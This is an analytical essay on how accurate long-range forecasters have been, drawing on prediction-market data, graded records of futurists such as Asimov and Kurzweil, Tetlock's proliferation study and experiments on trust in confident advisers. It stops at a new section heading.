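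People who bet for fun still lose money when they are wrong, so a prediction market can produce accurate prices even if none of its traders cares about informing anyone. In Cato Podcast's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that traders who want to have fun or reduce a financial risk pay for the markets, while everyone else can read the prices free. The markets therefore cover whatever people like to trade on. The boom in trading is poor evidence of whether the public wants accurate forecasts, because traders may have other motives and people who only read the prices add nothing to the volume.

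In his article for Asterisk, Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market, looked for signs of demand from readers. He sorted about 194,000 markets and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful to people other than the traders. Trading on those markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026, so they had almost no part in the boom in trading. If his figures are comparable with Pew's, that is roughly 2% of all trading in April 2026. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a reason to criticize prediction markets, and his definition of "useful" excludes elections. But a different definition would have to add a great deal of trading to make the useful share large.

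He did find demand for markets on wars and other immediate dangers. During the Iran war of 2026, energy traders and shipping companies had an obvious use for the odds, and the news media increasingly quoted them. Few people have used other accurate or well-designed forecasts. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, but they attracted only about $8,000 each, and no hospital system or government agency seems to have adopted them. They also weren't very accurate. One put the chance of a surge in German cases at 3% a week before it happened. Metaculus, where Schwarz used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years but has had little effect on institutions.

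These examples fit Hanson's explanation, but some of the neglect may have practical causes. Finance Magnates reports in *Funds Are Watching Prediction Markets But Not Using Them Yet, Report Finds* that investment funds are interested in the data but find it hard to fit into their existing systems. Pundits have less excuse, since anyone can now prove their foresight in public. Hanania observes in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that you wouldn't expect pundits and intellectuals to use these markets to prove theirs.

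Sport may eventually help prediction markets on more serious topics. CEI's *Sports dominate prediction markets* argues that sport brings in traders and money that can support other topics, and cites Kalshi's own figure that over a third of its sports traders go on to trade in other markets. That figure doesn't show whether they move to topics like inflation or to celebrity gossip. Schwarz's data, which end in March 2026, show no sign yet that the money is spreading to useful questions.

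The boom is even less informative about long-range forecasts. Schwarz found that even among useful questions, most trading was on those that resolve within 90 days. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the markets haven't revolutionised society as he once expected, perhaps because they don't cover the questions that people most disagree about. Many of those questions are conditional, far off or hard to resolve, such as whether building more homes will lower rents. Long-range contracts also tie up traders' money. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in twenty years is worth only about 46 cents today, so unless the platform pays interest, traders have little reason to buy one, even if many people want to know the answer.

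## How accurate long-range forecasts prove when someone checks

Hardly anyone bets on events twenty years away, so the best way to measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts is to compare old ones with what happened. Many famous forecasters might do well in such a comparison. A bad forecaster can stay respected for many reasons, but that doesn't show that any particular respected forecaster is bad. Someone whose record nobody has checked may still be right most of the time and deserve some of their authority.

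### Two verdicts on the futurists

In 2022 two writers checked the records of famous people who had written about the future. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thought they had done about as well as you might expect of a reasonably thoughtful person, but Dan Luu, a software engineer, thought most of the ones he looked at had done terribly.

Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting anything so far ahead. To test this, he asked the firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Because they were famous for entertaining stories, he hoped to avoid selecting people who had happened to guess right. Arb collected about a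 third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction about technology it could find, and graded those with a horizon of at least thirty years.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous ones | Share right, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

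Some long-range forecasts have been strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but he wrongly expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

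Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examined eight people closely. Five had made too few precise predictions whose dates had passed, so he gave percentages only for the other three. Patrick Dixon, who writes and speaks about business trends, got 10% of his predictions right in a 1998 book. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, and the physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku got 3% right in the first part of a 1997 book.

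Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy is much better than his score. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded a company with him, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. Luu went through the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited, found 59 that he could grade, and judged four of them right.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Much of the disagreement between Luu and Karnofsky comes from whom they sampled. People get onto a list of futurists by making bold claims about the future, which usually fail, whereas novelists don't need to be bold in their essays. The novelists may still be a favourable sample, since science fiction that looks silly fifty years later is less likely to become a classic. Even if Karnofsky is right that thoughtful people can foresee some technology decades ahead, the people with the most authority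 as futurists may not be able to, and Luu's sample is better evidence about them.

They also treat vague claims differently. Arb warned that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a year, a technology and a measurable level. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave an undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asked whether computers would make professional sport too predictable, and another saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" find its fullest use. He would not have graded either, because nothing could have proved them wrong. He also objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the percentages instead of counting them as misses. But even if every ambiguous case counts as a miss, Asimov and Clarke were right on more than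 a third of their predictions, and Luu accepts that all three novelists did much better than his futurists.

Kurzweil is the only forecaster both discuss, and they interpret the same data differently. In 2020, volunteers graded 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). Of all the individual grades, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu calls this total meaningless because many volunteers skipped questions. He prefers to average the grades for each prediction, and by that method only three of the 105 (3%) are close enough to 1 to count as true.

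Luu's method averages the ratings, which pushes results towards the middle of the scale. If eight people out of ten call a prediction true and two call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Only 32 predictions, or 30%, count as false by this method, compared with the 52% that Karnofsky reports. Averaging therefore lowers both the share of Kurzweil's predictions that count as true and the share that count as false. Karnofsky's description of the record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine" is generous by either method.

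Futurists can also raise their hit rates by making easy predictions. According to Luu, Kurzweil's exciting predictions failed and his successes were mostly dull. For example, he correctly predicted that the economy would not collapse and that many deaf people would have cochlear implants in 2019. Luu argues that forecasters shouldn't get credit for boldness if only their timid predictions come true, and this seems right.

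To account for easy predictions, Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for things people already generally knew, to 5. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, both slightly better than their overall figures. Heinlein was right about one and wrong about 16. Easy hits therefore seem to explain most of Heinlein's modest success but not Asimov's or Clarke's. The ratings aren't very reliable, though, because Arb's scorers already knew what had happened. Hindsight bias could have made the hits look easier than they were. It could also have raised their ratings, because Arb described the top grade as "prescient", a word people normally use for predictions that came true.

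Only 25 of the 458 predictions were really informative, meaning that they were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear. Graders can also disagree even when they follow the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and grade them on Arb's scale. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched ones the human graders had also extracted, and seven of those ten received the same grade from both. The model generally graded more harshly.

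Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine", and a hit rate means little without one. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved public bets, according to Luu, mainly by waiting for someone to make a wild claim and taking the other side. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. His record shows good judgement about which claims to bet against, but nobody could use it to picture the world in thirty years. Without probabilities or a baseline, Asimov's and Clarke's hit rates show little more than that they were not guessing blindly.

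### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, who had made scenario planning famous, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. One of Kahn's biographers called it the most important single work in futurology and said it made him the leader of the field. Kahn therefore had his authority 33 years before anyone could check the book, and he died in 1983, 17 years before that check was possible.

*The Year 2000* lists a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade them in 2002. About 45% had come true. The forecasts with the highest marks included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps using satellites and "light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. The lowest marks went to human hibernation, cheap and reasonably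 effective missile defence, and nuclear explosions for mining.

Kahn and Wiener's hit rate is almost the same as Asimov's and Clarke's, and just as hard to interpret without a baseline. But Kahn and Wiener also gave some idea of how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. The items on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations were roughly even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each item on the main list a chance of more than 83%.

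If the forecasters meant 90% for each item, their average Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser considers a more generous reading, in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%. Even at 65% for every item, the score would be 0.29, still worse than saying 50% every time.

Karnofsky draws a different lesson. He sees a pattern in which people get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence, and he thinks their accuracy matters more than their overconfidence. For a reader in 1967, however, the two were hard to separate. A list of a hundred possible inventions is useful even if only about half of them arrive, but a company that believed nearly all of them were coming would have spent a lot of money on ones that never did, such as hibernation.

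### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Philip Tetlock's 25-year study avoids several of these problems, because the forecasters gave probabilities for fixed dates and the researchers compared those probabilities with baselines. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secession and changes to national borders. They chose these subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance to do well, since borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly but do sometimes change.

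The table gives average Brier scores. One baseline always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the same probability, equal to the event's actual frequency.

| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Non-specialists | "No change" | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
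| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. Border specialists averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the 0.092 of people who did not specialise in borders. Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate over longer periods, but error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

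When the proliferation specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all became declared nuclear powers, chances of between 71% and 75%, while non-specialists gave them between 51% and 54%. Specialists did not simply predict proliferation more often, since they gave Iraq a lower chance than non-specialists did, at 37% against 49%. Their worst mistake was Iran, to which they gave a 52% chance.

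The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helped people forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes because the causes differ in how regular they are. Specialists have an advantage when causes are moderately regular. If causes are very regular, everybody gets the answer right, and if they are chaotic, nobody does. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs particular materials and skills, and usually a reason to feel threatened. A border can change because of a civil war, a collapsing empire or a referendum, and a person who understands secession in Canada may know little about Ethiopia. Treisman's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and two subjects are too few to test it.

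The data are also limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in borders. Participants classified their own expertise and answered at a rate of about one country a minute. The specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers depends on just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists' lead was statistically significant, but they treated the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country as separate observations, although one event, such as Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test, could settle several of them. They therefore understate the uncertainty.

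Another weakness is that 65% of all the answers were zero. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so nobody could answer 2%, and the researchers told people to round down if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. Anyone who answered zero for Sweden got a perfect Brier score on that question. Easy answers like this lowered everyone's average and made the scores look better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The comparisons with "no change" and with the other group are more informative, because the easy countries lower the scores on both sides.

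Even those baselines are not very demanding. The rule based on the actual frequency uses a number no forecaster could have known in advance, but it gives Sweden the same chance as North Korea. A short checklist would be harder to beat. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. If that is true, much of the expertise lies in knowing what to ask. They would like to test in a new tournament whether the checklist can turn other people into "instant experts".

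The study gives some support to the view that experts can deserve trust over 25 years, but only in one subject and one stretch of history. It doesn't show whom to trust over longer periods. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war at 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred, while the others put it at 13% and 42%. Because the hundred-year estimates are so close, favoring the specialists for their better record hardly changes the forecast.

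### Climate projections

Unlike futurists and political experts, climate scientists have the advantage of a physical model of what they are forecasting. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with the measurements within the margin of error.

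A climate projection forecasts both how much greenhouse gas and other pollution will be in the air, which depends on economies and governments, and how much the planet will warm in response, which depends on physics. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by comparing projected and observed warming per unit of extra heating. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 units of heating, but there were only 0.8 units and the planet warmed by 0.4°C. The projected temperature rise was 50% too high, but the warming per unit was correct, at 0.5°C. After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with what happened.

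The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen, a NASA scientist, published in 1988. His middle scenario projected about 50% more warming than occurred over the next three decades. Much of the excess came from his assumptions about methane and about the refrigerant gases that governments soon agreed to phase out because they were destroying the ozone layer. His model's response to a given amount of heating was close to the real climate's.

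Unmet conditions are a good excuse for the modellers' misses, because they published their assumptions in advance as numbers. But a town planner in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature in 2017 needed both the assumptions and the warming predicted from them to be right, so the unadjusted result is the relevant one for that planner. Forecasting warming was also less impressive in 2007, when extending the recent trend would have done nearly as well, than in the early 1970s, when the world had not warmed for about thirty years. The 17 projections also address much the same question, since they all concern one planet.

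### What the accurate forecasters had

The more successful forecasts mostly concerned things that change slowly, which are easier for everyone to predict, including people who know nothing about them. Specialists' advantage over other people seems to depend more on understanding the mechanism, since they did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even though both change slowly.

Luu's futurists often went wrong by extending a slow, well-measured trend without asking what produced it. The writer Alvin Toffler noted in 1970 that the fastest human travel had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine what would come next. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them at home. Kurzweil said in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a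 year every year and would be rising by more than a year within a decade, after which people could in effect stop getting closer to death. The real increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, which can't go on indefinitely. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for gains of more than a year from 2011 to 2029.

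Luu contrasts the futurists with people who had inside knowledge of a subject, such as the Microsoft executives who saw in the 1990s that the web browser could become more important than any operating system. These examples are weaker evidence than his list of futurists, because he chose them from memory for having been right. Inside knowledge is also clearly not enough for an accurate forecast, since Steve Ballmer had equally good information when he was running Microsoft and dismissed the iPhone.

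Luu also noticed that his better forecasters reviewed their mistakes, while the futurists publicized their correct predictions. It makes sense that feedback would help, but long-range forecasters get very little of it, and EIA still overestimated coal despite regularly reviewing its forecasts. The proliferation specialists probably learned from shorter feedback cycles, since intelligence about weapons programmes came in year by year.

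Many of the forecasts that made people famous lack all of this. Ehrlich started from population, which changes slowly and fairly predictably, but he forecast famine, which also depends on crop yields, trade and war. When the 1970s passed without the famines he had announced, a later edition of *The Population Bomb* changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". A forecast of the world economy in 2050 has no agreed mechanism behind it, and the speaker is paid long before any feedback arrives.

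The proliferation specialists had the best 25-year record in any of these studies, but they have gained nothing from it because Tetlock and colleagues had promised them anonymity to spare them embarrassment if they were wrong.

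## Whether people stop trusting a forecaster whose record they see

Publishing a bad forecaster's record should reduce the forecaster's authority if people trust the forecaster only because they haven't seen it, but should make little difference if Robin Hanson is right that audiences mostly want something other than accuracy. Psychologists have tested part of this by giving people an adviser and controlling what they learn about the adviser's past answers.

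### Confident advisers

When people can't see an adviser's record, they often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit called the confidence heuristic. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) argue that people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence then persuades others. The habit is often sensible, since a friend who is certain of the way to the station probably knows it. But a paid adviser may gain from sounding certain even without knowing the answer.

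How confidence relates to accuracy also depends on what people are confident about. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were true. Confidence in a particular judgement was associated with greater accuracy, but confidence in one's abilities in general was associated with lower accuracy.

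Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how people respond when an adviser's confidence doesn't match the adviser's accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an estimate from a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could revise their own. More accurate estimates improved their chances of winning $100.

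Each participant had one of four advisers. The confident ones were 95% sure on average, and the cautious ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the right ten-pound band and the inaccurate ones always missed it by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight each time. For five more photographs, every adviser gave the right answer without saying how sure they were, and participants no longer learned the true weight. At the end, participants rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

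| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Five right out of five | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| None right out of five | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisers a little and hurt the inaccurate ones more, but their accuracy mattered far more than either effect. Judging from the published statistics, accuracy accounted for about 44% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The difference in how confidence affected the two groups accounted for about 9%.

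Sah and colleagues also measured influence, meaning how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Participants moved 84% of the way on average after an accurate record and 54% after an inaccurate one. Accuracy accounted for about 15% of the variation in influence, and confidence made no significant difference. So advisers who lost a lot of credibility by failing five times in a row still seem to have kept a good deal of influence. Participants had some reason to keep following the advice, because they believed the adviser had a better picture. The 54% may also be too high, because the measure counts a move away from the advice as influence.

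### When the record is missing or costs something

In the second study, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. After each photograph, some learned how far off the adviser had been, some did not, and some could buy the information. The table shows how far participants moved their answers towards the advice.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
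|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Participants given no information also rated confident advisers as more credible, at 3.54 against 3.20. These effects are modest, with confidence accounting for about 6% of the variation in credibility and 7% in influence.

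Participants gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility score of 4.41 when they could see the adviser's record and 3.54 when they couldn't. The adviser's influence was about the same in both cases, at 84% and 89% respectively. People apparently doubted an adviser they couldn't check but followed the advice anyway. A survey of public trust in futurists could therefore underestimate how much futurists affect what people believe.

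When people could buy information about their adviser's record, 53% of those with a cautious adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. On average, people bought it for 1.58 of the five photographs with a cautious adviser and 0.63 with a confident one. The adviser's confidence accounted for about 9% of the variation. Confidence seems to protect advisers partly by making people less curious about their record. Among participants who didn't buy the information, confident advisers had about twice as much influence as cautious ones (83% against 42%). Among buyers, the two had almost the same influence. Buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the purchase may not explain the whole difference.

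Participants had to give up one lottery ticket to check one answer, and a perfect estimate earned only two, so declining was often reasonable. But looking up a columnist's old forecasts takes hours and usually earns the reader nothing. Sah and colleagues point out that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are especially hard to check.

People may not notice milder overconfidence even when they are shown a forecaster's record. In an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, which Sah and colleagues discuss, two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. They always favoured the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one exaggerated the probabilities, saying 80%, for example, when the chance of a rise was 65%. People preferred that adviser even though they saw the outcomes. Saying 80% instead of 65% raises the expected Brier penalty by only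 0.0225, which nobody could notice by watching. Tetlock's overconfident political experts resemble this adviser more than they resemble one who is wrong five times out of five.

### Status against a record

A famous forecaster usually has status as well as confidence. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) compared presumed credibility, which comes from status, with experienced credibility, which comes from a record people have seen.

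Their first experiment tested only the effect of an adviser's record. They showed 107 business students in Turkey price charts for twelve unnamed stocks. One group also saw an adviser's forecasts, which missed the actual prices by about 3% on average. A second group saw forecasts that missed by about 15%. A third group saw only the charts and the outcomes. All the students then forecast twelve new stocks, received identical advice and could revise their forecasts.

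Students who had seen the good record moved 42% of the way to the advice, while those who had seen the bad record or no record moved 18%. Taken at face value, this means that publishing a good record increases a forecaster's influence and publishing a bad one doesn't reduce it.

The second experiment is a reason for caution. It used 93 different students and the same twelve stocks, but showed no record. Students moved 47% of the way toward advice attributed to "a well-known financial analyst" and 24% of the way toward advice attributed to a taxi driver. (Taxi drivers in Turkey often talk to passengers about the economy, so this source was more plausible than it may sound.) Students told nothing about the source moved 40%, not significantly less than the group with the analyst.

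An anonymous source without a record had an influence of 18% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The students in the first had already studied twelve charts with their outcomes, which may have made them more confident in their own forecasts. A source with a bad record also had an influence of 18%, so a bad record seems to do no harm when compared with the first figure but serious harm when compared with the second. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people. On another of the researchers' measures, which ignores whether people moved towards the advice or away from it, even a good record made no significant difference.

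The last two experiments combined status with a record. Önkal and colleagues ran one with 65 students and the other with 82 professionals from industries such as banking, energy and IT who regularly give or receive financial advice. The table shows how far each group moved towards the advice.

| Source of the advice | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known analyst, good record | 46% | 45% |
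| Well-known analyst, bad record | 15% | 36% |
| Taxi driver, good record | 31% | 34% |
| Taxi driver, bad record | 16% | 25% |

For the students, the record accounted for about 27% of the variation and status had no significant effect. For the professionals, the record accounted for about 7% and status for about 8%. A well-known analyst with a bad record influenced the professionals about as much as a taxi driver with a good one.

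Önkal and colleagues suggest that professionals may be sensitive to an adviser's status because they are aware of their own. Professionals may also know that twelve stock forecasts are weak evidence of skill, since luck plays such a large part in share prices. That is a good reason to give the record less weight, and it could justify relying on reputation if there were better evidence behind it. But the label described the analyst only as well known and having extensive knowledge.

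The results are imprecise because each group had about 20 professionals. The researchers also left out the 28% of the professionals' revisions that moved away from the advice or went beyond it. The students moved further toward the advice of the analyst with a good record than toward that of the taxi driver with one, so a larger sample might have shown that status affected the students too. Still, the professionals' results are more worrying for long-range forecasting, because most buyers of such forecasts are professionals.

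### Confidence without a claim

Some experiments seem to contradict the finding that people punish overconfidence once they see the results. In three studies reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that group members still viewed overconfident colleagues positively after learning those colleagues' actual ability.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*. They asked 444 people to choose a partner for a quiz about the emotions on people's faces, with a chance to win $50. Some participants read statements in which one candidate said he had done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos in which the candidates only talked about their backgrounds, one with his arms spread over the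 neighbouring chairs and the other hunched and quiet. Then all the participants learned that both candidates had scored below average.

Before the scores came out, about two-thirds of the participants chose the confident candidate, whether they had read his claim or watched his manner on video. Afterwards, only 40% of those who had read the claim still chose him, compared with 67% of those who had watched the video. The man in the video hadn't said anything false, but a later experiment with 536 people found that a confident manner lost more support when participants thought it was about the quiz. Everyone watched the same videos, which showed one man nodding as he tapped confidently at a tablet and another hesitating. When participants believed the men were taking the practice quiz, the share choosing the confident one fell from 83% to 47% after the scores came out. When they believed the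 men were rating products online, it fell only from 77% to 63%.

People held confidence against a candidate mainly when they could connect it to a particular performance that turned out badly. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes Meikle on Kenneth Adelman, a former American official who predicted that the invasion of Iraq would be a "cakewalk". Meikle says the word left almost no room for denial, because a single death would be enough to dispute it. A pundit who only sounds sure about where the world is heading takes less of a risk. The headline study by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that this general confidence may also be the less reliable sign of accuracy, although the study measured what people thought of their own abilities, not how they behaved.

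Some people distrust extreme confidence even without seeing a forecaster's record. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) measured how reflective people were using puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

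Varied confidence is a sensible cue, because a forecaster who is 90% sure of everything is probably ignoring the differences between questions. But a forecaster who learns that thoughtful readers like moderate, varied probabilities can supply them without knowing any more about the future.

People also judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which advisers who agreed with participants more often had more influence than equally accurate advisers who agreed less, as long as participants didn't learn the right answers. Agreement can help people identify the better adviser if their mistakes are independent of the adviser's. If you are right 71% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will then agree with you on about 63% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time on about 54%.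 Agreement stops being a useful guide when people share the same mistakes, as members of a political camp often do, because an adviser with exactly your prejudices will agree with you every time. With a thirty-year forecast, nobody learns the right answer for thirty years, so readers may spend all that time favouring forecasters who share their views.

### Stock analysts, online tipsters and pundits

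The clearest evidence outside the laboratory that a bad record hurts a forecaster comes from stock analysts, whose forecasts of company profits anyone can check within months. *Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts* (Kubik and Hong, 2000) found that prestigious brokerages were more likely than others to dismiss analysts with a poor forecasting record. Analysts with poor records who stayed were more likely to lose responsibility for the largest and most closely followed companies.

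Employers reward optimism as well as accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell, and across the profession during the stock market mania of the late 1990s. The brokerages could see the analysts' records, but they seem to have cared about accuracy until optimism became more profitable. This supports Hanson's view, at least for employers with something to sell.

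Bad tipsters can be more popular online than good ones. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) examined 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They estimated that 28% of these people gave valuable advice, 17% gave advice that made no difference, and 55% gave harmful advice, which lost an average of 2.3% a month after adjusting for risk. The skilled tipsters had fewer followers than either of the other groups, posted less often, and were more willing to go against the crowd. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* reports that frequent, entertaining engagement seemed to matter most for popularity.

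StockTwits posts are public, but turning them into a record of accuracy takes a great deal of work. Kakhbod and colleagues needed a statistical model to separate skill from luck. Hanson could cite StockTwits as an example of people ignoring accuracy even with their own money at stake, but an ordinary follower faces a far larger obstacle to seeing the record than Sah's participants who had to pay for information. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that followers could still do better by using simple clues, such as how often someone posts. In their model, followers would move towards better tipsters if the platform tracked quality, but they haven't tested this on real users.

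There is much less evidence about pundits. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to a columnist's readership after someone publishes a scorecard. Individual careers like Paul Ehrlich's can't settle the question, because nobody knows how large his audience would have been if the famines he predicted had come. A scorecard could also reach mainly people who already disliked the pundit, in which case a stable audience wouldn't show that its members had seen the record and not cared.

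### An experiment with real readers

The laboratory results show that people can use a record when it is free and easy to read, but not how many people want one. Sah's participants could win money by being accurate, and Önkal and colleagues ran their experiments as forecasting competitions, so both groups of participants had a reason to care about accuracy. If most newspaper readers want entertainment or reassurance, they might ignore the same information, so these experiments can't refute Hanson.

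These experiments also leave out much of what makes long-range forecasts hard to judge. Participants learned the outcomes within seconds, had no history with the adviser and could identify each mistake without argument. Someone who has followed a futurist for twenty years may have built friendships, investments or a career around the forecasts, and may excuse errors that a student guessing weights has no reason to excuse. Confident advisers had the most influence when participants had no information about accuracy, which is the condition most like a long-range forecast. That comparison is reasonable for the decades before the outcome, but it provides little evidence of how people react when the date arrives.

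A large news site could run a more informative experiment. It would choose, say, forty commentators who made dated forecasts at least ten years ago, and have independent judges score the forecasts against a simple baseline. The site would randomly divide its readers into four groups. One would see the commentators' new articles as usual. Another would see each author's record, including the misses, in a box beside the article. A third would see a box of the same size listing the author's prizes and affiliations, and the fourth would see a link to the record instead of a box. Every record would be real, and some would be good, so that the researchers could tell whether readers were reacting to bad forecasting or to the box itself.

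The researchers should measure belief and attention separately. They could pay some readers for accuracy and others a flat fee, ask them all for probabilities before and after an article, and then track for a year whether they kept reading its author. If a bad record changed what people believed but not what they read, the audience would be getting something besides accuracy from the author. If it changed neither, even among readers paid for accuracy, readers probably didn't believe or understand the record. If only the readers paid for accuracy responded, that would be strong evidence for Hanson's view. The group with the link would show how much of the problem comes from the effort of checking.

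Such an experiment needs many readers, because the effects may be small. Suppose 40% of readers normally return to an author within a month and a bad record lowers this to 37%. The researchers would need about 4,100 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few popular authors attracted most of the readers. A large site has enough readers, but it would have to persuade its commentators to take part, and those with the most to lose could refuse. A public agency such as EIA could run a simpler version by sending its review of past errors to a random half of the planners who download its projections. A few months later, it would ask all of them how wide a range of energy prices they were preparing for.

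## Whether a score can tell skill from luck in time

Printing a commentator's record beside each article would help readers only if the record showed whether the commentator was skilled or just lucky. A record can show that for someone like Bill Flack, who answered about three hundred short-term questions in a tournament. Long-range forecasters have far fewer resolved forecasts, and those forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. Many of their forecasts also concern events that have never happened before.

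### How many questions it takes

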